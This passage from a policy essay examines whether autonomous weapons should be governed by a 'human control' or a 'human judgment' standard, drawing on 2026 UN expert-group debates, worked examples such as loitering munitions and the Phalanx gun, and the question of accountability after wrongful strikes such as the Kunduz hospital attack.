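Finally, people can control a weapon by interacting with it during use. A crew can switch off the system that protects its vehicle from rockets if the surroundings make the system dangerous to use. Some robotic sentry guns can find and track a target by themselves, but a person in a control centre decides whether to fire.

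Supervision is the form of control that people most readily imagine, but SIPRI, like Hawley, doubts that people can do it reliably and warns against depending on it alone. It cites a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ₕ is the number of people, *N*ᵥ the number of vehicles and *N*ₚ the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One vehicle with one payload needs three people. Twenty such vehicles would need 41 people, which would remove much of the advantage of using a swarm. If the formula is roughly right, armies that want large numbers of autonomous weapons will have to rely mostly on limiting the weapons and their surroundings.

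These forms of control can partly make up for one another. Article 36 suggests that a weapon with a broad target description might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow description. By the same logic, a weapon that nobody can recall might still be under adequate control if it searches a small, empty stretch of sea for five minutes. The right mix depends on context, as American officials say, but a commander who loosens one limit has to tighten another.

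Supporters also disagree less than the American complaint about "divergent interpretations" suggests. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for Sweden's defence research agency, found that definitions differ but share several elements. These are close to Article 36's list and include control of the context, an understanding of the weapon and its environment, predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability.

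### Control over a weapon's effects

On 1 September 2026, the ICRC told the Group of Experts that international humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself, the ICRC said, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It added that the requirement to control effects follows from existing rules and is not new.

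The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues from existing law, which prohibits weapons that people cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Users do not choose an autonomous weapon's exact target, so before switching it on they must assess every strike it might make across the whole area and period of operation, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks people can do this only under strict limits that keep the number of possible outcomes small. It compares using a weapon whose output users cannot understand or predict at all to "blind firing".

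This reasoning explains why the ICRC wants to restrict such weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus could be a military target when a commander activates the weapon but no longer be one when the weapon fires. A warship is much less likely to switch to civilian use in that time.

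Several governments hold similar views. Bulgaria told the same United Nations session that the law requires control of a weapon's effects but not constant direct control of the weapon. Sri Lanka disagreed, saying that real-time control was necessary and that accepting "indirect" control would let programming before a mission replace supervision. But it also said it understood the practical difficulties and welcomed efforts to find a compromise.

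Norway gave three reasons for keeping a focus on human control, each a requirement that this focus underscores. First, people must have a central role in the use of force. Second, they must interpret the law and apply it to the facts, making the necessary judgments about distinction, proportionality and precautions. Third, they must be able to apply those judgments to the weapon, by directing and limiting it so that its operation and effects match what the chain of command intended.

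The first two reasons are weak grounds for preferring "control" to "judgment". Either word can express that people matter, and the second reason is entirely about judgment. The third is much stronger, because a person can judge correctly and still be unable to act on that judgment. Norway also described the purpose of control in terms of carrying out intentions, which shows that the two sides differ little about the aim.

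Pakistan developed the third reason by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander who assesses an attack diligently satisfies a rule that requires only care, even if he cannot constrain what the weapon does next. This distinction is the best answer to the view that "judgment" covers everything "control" does.

Ireland proposed that people keep the ability to give effect to their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system when threats arrive within seconds, and Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer call off the attack. Norway replied that the proposal did not mean constant direct control, but that if the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. On that reading,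 a missile defence system that engages targets only briefly could comply, but a weapon that searches for targets for hours would normally need some way to recall it.

### How far does the American objection reach?

The objection is sound if control means operating the weapon by hand. A rule requiring that would ban useful missile defences, and people with complete control of their weapons still make terrible mistakes. Sharkey's guidelines and Sri Lanka's position are the most vulnerable to this criticism, although neither calls for people to steer the weapon.

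The United States' objection to "human control" has little force when the term means control over a weapon's effects, because the United States asked for much the same thing at the September 2026 session. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate objected to a draft that said people "can" limit a weapon's effects, because he thought the wording too weak. He said people need to limit those effects as the law requires and direct them against military objectives. He also said three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. These requirements are nearly the same as the ICRC's "anticipate, direct and limit".

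Two of the American arguments from 2018 are also much weaker when control is understood this way. The ICRC agrees that control serves the existing law and is not an end in itself, and supporters can accept that autonomous functions sometimes increase control in this sense.

The remaining disagreement is about what people must be able to do after a weapon is activated, and which measures a text should require. The United States would require measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack only "to the extent feasible". The ICRC regards the listed measures, including the ability to deactivate a weapon, as a minimum that always applies, although the details can vary. This dispute is about military practice, so changing "control" to "judgment" would not settle it.

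Supporters still leave the thresholds vague. The ICRC told the session that the draft measures set no precise maximum for area or time, and Article 36 says its framework does not clearly mark where control becomes insufficient. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the organisation Sharkey chaired, count the "constructive ambiguity" of "meaningful human control" among its advantages because it makes dialogue easier. Ambiguity is useful when governments begin to talk, but less useful once they have to comply. One government could let a weapon search for radars for half an hour and another for two days, and both could claim to control its effects.

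A standard without a numerical threshold can still exclude a lot. Under the ICRC's test, a commander must be able to assess every strike that the weapon might make. He probably can if it searches for warships for an hour in waters closed to civilian traffic, but he cannot if it searches a city for vehicles for a week. Governments would argue about the cases in between, as they would about "appropriate" judgment. The American phrase is vaguer on its own because it doesn't specify what a person must be able to foresee or do, although the conditions in the 2019 American paper supply some of this. Governments that want sharper thresholds can write limits for particular kinds of weapon, such as the one-hour rule in the 1907 mines treaty.

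Some supporters care less about the term "human control" than its critics assume. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch told states they should explicitly prohibit systems that inherently lack "meaningful human control, or context-appropriate human judgment and control". It added that how a text describes the idea matters more than which term it uses.

### Is it wrong for a machine to decide to kill?

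Some supporters also raise a moral objection that no improvement in accuracy or control over effects can resolve. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the Holy See and others hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. Human Rights Watch makes the related objection that weapons that target people cause a loss of human dignity.

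Suppose a commander lawfully intends to kill the enemy fighters in a trench, and an autonomous weapon kills all of them and nobody else. The weapon has carried out his intention, and he anticipated, directed and limited its effects. Someone who holds the moral objection would still say that something was wrong, because a sensor matched the fighters to a description and no person considered these particular people before they died.

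One reply is that the machine decided nothing. The ICRC writes that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human", although it also worries about losing human control and judgment in life-and-death decisions. Article 36 says that machines do not apply the law but only implement a process that a commander anticipates. On this view, the commander killed the fighters, just as he would have with artillery. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider each person in it either, so the objection seems to condemn much ordinary warfare.

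This reply shows that a person can remain responsible, but it shows less convincingly that a person made the choice that troubles the objector. Unlike an artillery shell, an autonomous weapon may kill one person and spare another nearby because of their shape, clothing or movement. The commander chose the target description, perhaps hours earlier, and the machine determined who fitted it. Whether this counts as "deciding" is partly a question about words. The remaining moral question is whether people are owed another human's attention before they are killed. Those who say yes need to explain why a distant gunner's very general attention is enough.

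A second reply is that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, insisting on a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. In the case that Lewis described, American soldiers attacked girls who were cutting grass in Kunar in May 2011, and having a person make the decision did not protect them. This argument depends on evidence that the weapons can distinguish lawful targets from other people well enough. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of breaking the law, because they might attack civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Someone who considers using such weapons wrong in itself would reject it even if it saved lives.

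If the moral objection is that no person considers whoever is about to die, "judgment" describes what is missing better than "control" does, and control over a weapon's effects doesn't provide it. This may be why the ICRC and Human Rights Watch ask for a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, whatever the rule on control requires. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target description represents people.

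Even that ban would not fully satisfy the principle, because the ICRC would still allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks and warships, which have crews. The ICRC can defend this distinction on legal and practical grounds, since a tank is easier to identify than a fighter and cannot become a civilian by putting down a rifle. Those who rely on the moral principle alone have the harder task of explaining why a machine may kill three soldiers inside a tank but not the one walking beside it.

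## Would the two standards treat the same weapon differently?

The two standards lead to the same decision about a gun that defends a ship for a few seconds and a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has just chosen. They can lead to different decisions about a weapon that spends hours searching for targets nobody has seen, or one that nobody can recall when the facts change.

### Care and capacity

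Pakistan drew its distinction between care and capacity on 1 September 2026, when the Group of Experts was discussing a draft sentence on control. The sentence allowed people to control an autonomous weapon directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that its use will comply with the law. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan objected that a state could satisfy this rule with a good-faith determination before launch, even if it could not constrain the weapon afterwards. Such a state would have taken care but lacked capacity, like a careful driver whose brakes fail.

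The United States' standard mainly requires care. In the United Nations transcript of that morning's session, the US delegate said people must judge in good faith what the law requires, based on the information available at the time, and then give effect to those judgments through direct or indirect control. That control can include steps taken before launch. He did not think existing law requires a specific finding that the weapon's use will be legal, or that such a finding is always possible. Pakistan welcomed part of this but said the two countries differed over what giving effect to a judgment requires.

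Ireland defended a requirement of capacity by arguing that the longer a weapon runs by itself, the more time passes between the judgment about the attack and the strike. A judgment made only once, before launch, therefore means less and less. Austria likewise rejected any wording that would make a single prior authorisation enough.

An officer reviewing an attack could turn the American position into three questions:

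1. Did tests and training give the commander good reason to expect that the weapon would do what he intended?
2. Did he assess the likely harm to civilians in good faith, on the information he had?
3. Did he take the precautions that were feasible, including any feasible way of stopping the weapon?

To apply a standard of human control, the officer would add one more:

4. Whenever the law might require a new judgment, could someone make the weapon act on it, or had the weapon's limits already ruled out any change that would matter?

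"Control" here means control over the weapon's effects, plus enough control over the weapon itself to keep controlling those effects after launch. No government has proposed either test in this form. The care test also requires some capacity for control, because the Pentagon requires weapons to stay within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. The United States always requires care but requires the capacity to intervene only where feasible, while the states that back Ireland's text require both.

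### A ship's gun with seconds to react

A Phalanx gun fires by itself at incoming missiles once the crew has switched it on. If a missile travelling at 300 metres a second appeared three kilometres from the ship, a person would have ten seconds to notice it, work out what it is and decide whether to fire.

The Phalanx gun passes the care test if a trained crew has checked for other aircraft and switches it on for a good reason. In 2018, the United States cited Phalanx as a weapon for which less human involvement might be more appropriate.

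Whether the gun passes the capacity test depends on how one reads Ireland's proposal that people must be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". In its objection about air defence, Singapore took this to mean constant human control, which it thought contradicted the idea of autonomy. Singapore was right that nobody could intervene meaningfully in ten seconds. If capacity meant being able to consider and stop each shot, Phalanx would fail the test, and a rule based on that reading would leave sailors with a worse defence.

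But the crew makes its legal judgment when it switches the gun on, not for each missile, and it can switch the gun off if an airliner turns towards the ship. Norway reads the Irish text as requiring that people be able to apply a judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires one, and the crew meets that requirement. Germany and Finland shared Singapore's worry and suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system", which would remove most of the problem.

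A limit on the number of engagements would work badly for this gun. The Czech Republic pointed out that a system facing several incoming threats may need to engage many of them in a very short time. If the crew had to reauthorize the gun after ten engagements, the eleventh missile in a salvo might get through.

Both tests also rule out the same misuse. A captain who leaves the gun in automatic mode in a busy strait in peacetime has not taken care. His crew also lacks real capacity because, even with a working off switch, nobody would have time to recognise a light aircraft and spare it. A reviewer therefore has to consider how fast events could unfold there, as well as whether the weapon has a switch.

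### A drone that finishes the attack alone

Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. This helps against jamming, which can cut the radio link between pilot and drone. The pilot picks a target on the video feed, the software locks on to it, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the link fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds.

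Like a Javelin missile, this drone is semi-autonomous under the US Department of Defense directive. It passes the care test if the pilot looked properly before locking on. It should also pass the capacity test. The pilot may be unable to call it off, but every weapon has a point of no return, as Finland noted. The pilot also chose this particular vehicle with its surroundings in view, and not much is likely to change in 18 seconds.

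A rule on autonomous weapons might not cover the drone, because the September draft excluded systems whose users determine the specific target. Norway understood "specific target" to mean one identified vehicle, such as the one with a certain licence plate, or one group travelling together, such as a convoy of tanks on a certain road. On that reading, three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not count as one specific target, even if the operator had identified each one.

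Brazil worried that this exclusion was too broad, because a state could exempt a weapon merely by naming its target, even if the operators had no idea of the conditions in which it would strike. Brazil therefore wanted people to determine the circumstances of the engagement as well as the target. Israel disagreed, arguing that people have already made the critical judgment once they have determined the target.

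The dispute matters little if a weapon flies for 18 seconds, but a good deal if it flies for two hours. By the time a long-range drone reaches the truck its operator chose, the truck may be parked outside a clinic. The rule would still not cover the drone on Israel's view, but it probably would on Brazil's. The drone would then fail the capacity test if nobody could recall it and nothing else limited the risk.

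The verdicts could also differ if the drone can choose a replacement target. It might lose sight of the truck behind some trees and lock on to another truck. If a fault causes the switch, the result is an unintended engagement, which American testing is supposed to make less likely. If the designers intended the switch, the Pentagon would treat the drone as an autonomous weapon and review it, but could approve it.

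Supporters of human control would be stricter. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted assurances that only a person can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. Belgium wanted that person to be an operator of the system, so that a manufacturer's employee could not approve the change. Turkey, however, asked for wording that would let weapons complete their missions when jamming disrupts communications.

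Engineers could avoid the problem by programming the drone to break off when it loses its target. As Finland observed, onboard software can still abort an attack after people no longer can. The army would waste some drones, but only the pilot would choose the target.

### A munition that searches for hours

A loitering munition circles over an area until its sensor detects an object that matches a description, and then dives into that object. If the description is of a particular model of tank, the commander knows what kind of object the munition should hit, but not which one, where or when. That makes the munition autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

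An example with invented numbers shows why area and time matter. An army sends 30 munitions, each able to strike once, to search farmland for tanks. Let:

- *A* be the area, 100 square kilometres;
- *T* be the duration, 6 hours;
- *v* be the number of civilian vehicles that the sensors inspect per square kilometre per hour, 0.5;
- *p* be the share of those vehicles that the software mistakes for tanks, 1%.

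The expected number of wrongful strikes, *W*, is then:

*W* = *A* × *T* × *v* × *p* = 100 × 6 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3

The sensors inspect 300 civilian vehicles, and the munitions hit three of them on average. With the same traffic and the same software, smaller and shorter searches are much safer:

| Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles inspected | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
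| 10 km² | 30 minutes | 2.5 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 100 km² | 30 minutes | 25 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 10 km² | 6 hours | 30 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 100 km² | 6 hours | 300 | 3 | 95% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but the largest search covers 10 times the area of the smallest for 12 times as long, so the expected number of wrongful strikes is 120 times as high.

Even an error rate of 1% can also mean that a quarter of the strikes hit civilian vehicles, when these far outnumber the tanks. If the sensors scan ten tanks and 300 civilian vehicles, and the munitions destroy nine of the tanks and mistake 1% of the civilian vehicles for tanks, they make 12 strikes, three of them on civilian vehicles.

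The formula assumes steady traffic and independent mistakes, but real mistakes may come in clusters. For example, if the software tends to confuse combine harvesters with tanks, it will make many more mistakes at harvest time.

Under the care test, the commander must decide whether the danger to civilians is excessive compared with the advantage of destroying about nine tanks, and whether the munition is reliable enough to use. He must also consider feasible precautions, such as searching a smaller area or waiting until night, when there is less traffic. A careful commander might well reject the six-hour search. But US policy sets no maximum for *A*, *T* or *W*, so another commander could approve it and argue that he had judged in good faith.

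Under the capacity test, an officer could reject the plan without showing that the commander had judged badly. The officer would only have to show that nobody could foresee the circumstances of 300 encounters over six hours, or do anything if they changed. The commander would then have to shrink the search or use munitions he could recall. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group's draft from the previous December, listed types of target, duration, area and number of engagements among the things to limit. It gave no figures either, so two officers applying the capacity test might still disagree about a two-hour search of 30 square kilometres.

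Recall makes the largest difference when the commander's estimate is wrong. If people start to flee a nearby town three hours into the search and civilian traffic rises fivefold, the expected number of civilian vehicles hit is 1.5 in the first three hours and 7.5 in the next three, or nine in total instead of three. If someone recalls the munitions as soon as the traffic rises, the total stays at 1.5. Greater care at launch could have had the same effect only if the commander had foreseen the flight from the town.

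The United States acknowledged that a long time could pass between a judgment and its effects, but it would require ways of stopping an attack only where feasible. An attack fails both tests if the munitions have a working link and nobody uses it to stop them. If they have no link, stopping them was not feasible, so the attack can pass the care test.

One weakness of the care test as a standard for single attacks is that what is feasible for a commander depends on what his government bought years earlier. India remarked that the ability to deactivate a weapon is a feature of its design. A government that buys munitions without a communications link has, in effect, excused its commanders from recalling them. The Pentagon's reviewers could refuse to approve such a munition, but the directive does not require them to.

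A limit on engagements would also help. If the munitions had to stop after four strikes until a person authorised more, they would have hit about one civilian vehicle by then, and the person might notice the mistake on video. Norway called this a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent, and Egypt valued the limit as one of the few safeguards that people could count and verify. But the Chair dropped it from his September proposal because delegations disagreed about whether the text needed it as well as a limit on the scale of the operation.

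Italy feared that limiting the number of strikes per system would lead armies to use more systems. A commander who wanted 12 strikes, for example, could launch three groups of munitions with a limit of four each. The limit would have to apply to the whole attack to prevent this.

A treaty that set one maximum area for every attack would treat the farmland and a closed desert alike, even if the desert had a hundredth of the civilian traffic. In that desert, the six-hour search over 100 square kilometres would meet only three civilian vehicles, and *W* would be 0.03. The United States has given a similar example of a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, where the whole area is a military objective. Limiting the number of civilian vehicles that a search is likely to meet would make more sense, but other governments could not check an estimate of traffic as easily as a boundary or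 a timer.

The type of target matters as well. The ICRC proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would allow a search for tanks but not for pickup trucks that fighters sometimes use. The care test does not exclude any class of vehicle in advance. If the software mistook 20% of the civilian vehicles for fighters' trucks, it would make 60 false matches, twice the number of munitions the army has. A careful commander should reject that plan too, but only if he knows the error rate.

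### A weapon that nobody can call back

The facts can change after a weapon is launched, even if the commander made no mistake. For example, a commander might launch a weapon at noon that has no radio link and will search for enemy artillery until 2:00. A ceasefire begins at 1:00, and the weapon destroys a gun at 1:30.

The commander passes the care test unless he had reason to expect the ceasefire. If he knew that negotiators were about to sign, he should have waited or set a shorter search. Even if he passes the test, the strike would be "unintended" in the American sense, so it can defeat the aim of American policy when everyone involved exercised appropriate judgment.

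The attack fails the capacity test because from one o'clock the commander knows it should stop but cannot stop it. Norway argued that a judgment before launch would not always be enough, because the law requires constant care and people must reassess an attack as circumstances change.

Finland's remark about the point of no return is a serious objection here. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet few people would say that gunners lack control over its effects. So the capacity test must allow some delay between the last chance to intervene and the strike. Ireland's argument about time explains why the length of that delay matters. If there is a 5% chance each hour of a change that would make an attack wrong (another invented figure), the chance of such a change before the strike is less than 0.1% for a shell that flies for one minute and about 26% for a munition that searches for six hours.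 Neither Ireland nor Norway proposed a maximum delay, so the test has no clear threshold.

Under the December 2025 draft, states were to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time, that it could destroy or deactivate itself, or both. A weapon with a timer that switched it off after ten minutes might therefore pass the capacity test without a radio link, depending on where the commander used it.

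The United States objected to the words "in a timely manner" because the law of armed conflict does not set abstract time limits on weapons. It preferred wording modelled on the Convention's amended protocol on mines, under which states would take feasible measures to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer serves its military purpose. A ceasefire would presumably end that purpose. But no one can signal a weapon to stop if it has no communications link, so the American wording establishes when the weapon should stop but does not ensure that anyone can stop it.

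If civilians arrive instead, the weapon's sensors may detect people or extra vehicles near the gun, and its software could break off the attack. That safeguard would not work if two governments had signed an agreement, because no sensor could detect that. Even with civilians it is only partial, since an airborne camera will not detect a family sheltering in a cellar.

Engineers could also design a weapon to shut down whenever it loses contact. China mentioned that some small weapons already do this. Such a design would satisfy the capacity test, but an enemy could defeat the weapon by jamming it. The drone in the earlier case would also be useless under jamming, even though its pilot chose the target only seconds before. A sensible rule would therefore let a weapon continue briefly without contact towards a target that a person has chosen, but require it to stop if it is still searching for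 one.

### Who has to prove what?

| Case | Care: the American standard | Capacity: control over effects, kept after launch | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun defending a ship | Pass, if the crew had good reason to switch it on | Pass, if the crew can switch it off as conditions change | Yes, unless capacity means stopping every shot |
| Drone completing the last 500 metres alone | Pass, because the pilot chose the target | Pass, because little can change in 18 seconds | Yes, unless the drone may pick another target or flies alone for much longer |
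| Munition searching 100 km² for six hours | Depends on the commander's assessment of the risk | Fail without recall or much tighter limits | Often not |
| Weapon without recall when the facts change | Pass, if the change was not foreseeable | Fail, unless a short timer or other limits kept the risk small | No |

The two standards differ when a weapon searches for unknown targets for so long, or over so wide an area, that the original judgment may no longer fit the facts. The crew of the ship and the commander of the loitering munitions both use force against targets they did not know about at launch, but this alone does not separate the standards.

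The burden of proof also differs. In the Pentagon's senior reviews, it is on those who want to field the weapon. After an attack, it falls largely on the critics. A bad result does not show that the commander was careless, so the critics have to show that he ignored something he knew or failed to take a feasible precaution.

Under the capacity test, the state that uses the weapon has more to prove, because it must be able to point to the link, timer or limits that kept people in control of the effects. An inspector could check for these before a war, whereas evidence of care is mostly in the records of a particular attack, which an army may keep secret. But the inspector could not be sure that the link would work under jamming, or that anyone would be watching.

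Much therefore depends on the word "feasible". A state whose weapon could not be deactivated would fail the ICRC's minimum standard. The American wording leaves room for an excuse, as does Israel's, which would introduce the whole list of measures with "can include, where appropriate". Under either wording, critics would have to show that a link could have worked, probably without access to the weapon's design. The United States is right that recall is sometimes impossible. In those cases, the state could still carry the burden of proof by explaining in advance why its weapon has no link, and could limit the weapon to a shorter search over a smaller area to compensate.

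## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target?

Almost every government says the people who decide to use a weapon are responsible for that decision. It is less clear that anyone is guilty of the result if a commander launches a weapon carefully and lawfully and it destroys a bus full of civilians two hours later. The Chair of the Group of Experts, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to fill supposed accountability gaps in existing law, which places duties on people and states but not on machines. The United States denies that using an autonomous weapon creates such a gap.

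### The American argument

In its 2018 working paper, the United States rejected the concern that autonomous weapons remove individuals from responsibility. It argued that personnel are responsible for their decisions to use force whatever weapon they choose, so a lack of manual control does not create an "accountability gap". It said that a computer only applies the algorithms people have given it to the data from its sensors. Because machines are not "intervening moral agents", it argued, operators and their commanders remain responsible for how they use the system.

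The idea of "intervening moral agents" resembles a common legal rule about causation. In many legal systems, if a man lends his rifle to a neighbour who then decides to murder someone, the neighbour's free decision breaks the causal link between the lender and the death. If the man instead drops the rifle and it goes off and kills someone, the link remains because nobody else made a decision. The United States in effect treats an autonomous weapon like the dropped rifle, which seems right for existing weapons. Its critics accept much of this. Stop Killer Robots, for example, welcomed the statement in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

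For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant had a culpable state of mind as well as that he caused the harm. A man who kills someone by accidentally dropping his rifle, for example, is not a murderer. The American paper does not discuss this requirement. It concedes that current AI systems often work in ways that are opaque to their operators, which creates "trust and accountability issues", and it points to research on AI that can explain its reasoning as a remedy.

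### The argument for a gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the opposing argument in a 2007 article, also called *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, so Sparrow looked for someone to take the pilot's place:

- The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army about the system's limits. A machine that learns will also do things they neither intended nor predicted, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
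- The commander accepted a risk by using the machine. But the more autonomous it is, the less his orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to blame him.
- The machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that somebody be responsible for the deaths in it.

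Sparrow's argument is strongest for the machine he imagined, which acts for its own reasons, and much weaker for a munition that mistakes a combine harvester for a tank. People often hold others responsible for risks they chose to run, and a commander who releases 30 such munitions over farmland has chosen to run one. Still, Sparrow was right to worry about fairness. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish later used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. If a government insists that a human is always responsible, investigators may blame whoever sat nearest the console, as an Army board arguably did after a Patriot unit shot down an F-18 in 2003.

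Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made the argument a legal one in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They accepted that a commander who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be guilty, but they were concerned about unlawful attacks that nobody intended or could have foreseen. They thought civil lawsuits would fail too, because the law often protects armed forces and their contractors from such claims. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), they connected this accountability gap to victims' right to a remedy.

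In Geneva on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Panama said states must keep the concept of human control to determine who would be legally responsible if an autonomous weapon's operations led to a war crime. Sri Lanka said liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, so if control becomes a purely technical exercise, it will be "exceptionally difficult" to hold a commander responsible for a failure of the algorithm.

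Sri Lanka, however, argued for putting "human judgment" before "control". That order makes sense if the aim is criminal liability. A court needs someone who considered the attack and knew what it involved. An operator who approves strikes by reflex has control but has done neither. The need for a guilty mind is therefore at least as good a reason to require judgment as to require control.

### Three kinds of responsibility

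Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three different things.

| Kind | Who answers | Mental element | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual criminal liability | The person who committed or assisted the crime | Usually intent and knowledge; recklessness under some rules | Hard to prove if nobody knew what the weapon would hit |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Knew, or should have known, of subordinates' crimes | No use if only a machine went wrong |
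| State responsibility | The state | None in general, though some rules depend on what attackers could have known | Little in principle |

The gap argument mainly concerns individual criminal liability. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a defendant normally must have meant to cause a result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The war crime of attacking civilians means "intentionally" directing an attack at them. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is somewhat broader. It uses the word "wilfully", which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted in the *Galić* case of 2003 to include recklessness but not negligence. The United States has ratified neither the ICC statute nor the protocol, but its own military law includes offences based on negligence, such as dereliction of duty.

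Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that he "should have known" about. A machine cannot commit a crime, so if no person has committed one, there was no crime for the superior to prevent or punish. The doctrine still applies if an officer ignores signs that his operators are using a weapon to murder civilians.

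Courts cannot easily extend these categories to machines. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, a lawyer from IHLYI, an observer organisation, pointed out that criminal law follows the principle of legality, under which a court may convict only for an act the law already defined as a crime. She wanted states to pass sufficiently specific national laws and to consider the liability of individuals at private companies who design, program or test the weapons.

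Autonomy affects state responsibility much less than individual responsibility. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so if its soldiers launch a weapon, the attack is the state's act whether or not anyone chose the target. If the attack is unlawful, the state must make reparation, even if no individual is guilty. But hitting the wrong target does not necessarily make an attack unlawful. If the commander took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the state can argue that it broke no rule. Even when the state did break a rule, civilians seldom have a court where they can sue a foreign army.

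### The Kunduz hospital

One of these kinds of responsibility can apply without another even when no autonomous weapon is involved. On 3 October 2015, for example, a crewed US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead: 24 patients, 14 staff and four people caring for patients.

US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The crew had meant to attack a government building some 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites loaded into the aircraft's systems. After evading a missile, they flew a wider circle, which made their targeting equipment less accurate. The coordinates they had received led them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that roughly matched a description relayed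 from Afghan forces.

There were still chances to avoid or stop the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody noticed that they matched a site on the no-strike list. MSF reached an American officer by telephone about 12 minutes into the attack. Commanders took another 17 minutes or so to realise what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

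Investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But they did not call the attack a war crime, because they thought the label was typically reserved for intentional acts, and the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but nobody faced criminal charges. Penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining. MSF called the punishments out of proportion to the destruction and said a grave breach of the law does not have to be intentional. It asked for an independent international inquiry, which never took place.

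The crew controlled their weapon throughout, and people exercised judgment at several stages, though badly. So neither human control nor human judgment ensures that anyone is criminally liable for a terrible mistake. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls this a "built-in accountability gap" in the law of armed conflict in *War Torts* (2022), since nobody has to pay for civilian harm that was unintended and lawful.

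Gaps in the law only partly explain why no one was tried for the Kunduz strike. American military law already had offences based on negligence, but commanders chose administrative penalties, and a new rule on autonomous weapons would not have changed that choice.

### Does autonomy widen the gap?

Suppose the army had sent an autonomous munition to Kunduz instead of a gunship, with a description of the building, and it had struck the hospital. The result under the ICC statute would probably be the same for an honest mistake. The gunship's crew lacked criminal intent because they misunderstood what they were attacking, and the person who launched the munition would lack it because he never thought about the hospital.

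The responsibility gap is wider when a human would have known at the last moment not to fire. A pilot who sees soldiers surrender and fires anyway is guilty of a crime. If a machine fires because its software cannot recognise a white flag, there may be nobody who intended the killing, and it would be treated as a malfunction rather than murder. There might be fewer such deaths in total, because a machine would never kill prisoners out of revenge, but the families of those killed by a malfunction would see nobody put on trial.

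Responsibility can also be divided among too many people. After the Kunduz strike, investigators could question the people who chose the building and learn what each had believed. With an autonomous weapon, one engineer may have selected the training data, another designed the tests, an official accepted a known error rate and a commander set the search area. Each decision may have been small and defensible. If the system is opaque, it is even harder to tell which decisions contributed to the error.

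In other cases, autonomy could make knowledge easier to prove, because testing can estimate the error rate in advance. In the earlier example of munitions searching farmland for tanks, the army could expect to hit about three civilian vehicles. A commander who had read that estimate could hardly claim to be surprised by the deaths.

He might still not be guilty under the ICC statute. He directed his attack at tanks, so he did not intentionally direct it at civilians. A prosecutor would instead have to charge him with launching a disproportionate attack, and show he knew the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. Hitting three civilian vehicles along with about nine tanks might not meet that test, depending on who was in the vehicles. The law would then treat the deaths as lawful collateral damage or as an accident, even though the army had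 predicted their number almost exactly.

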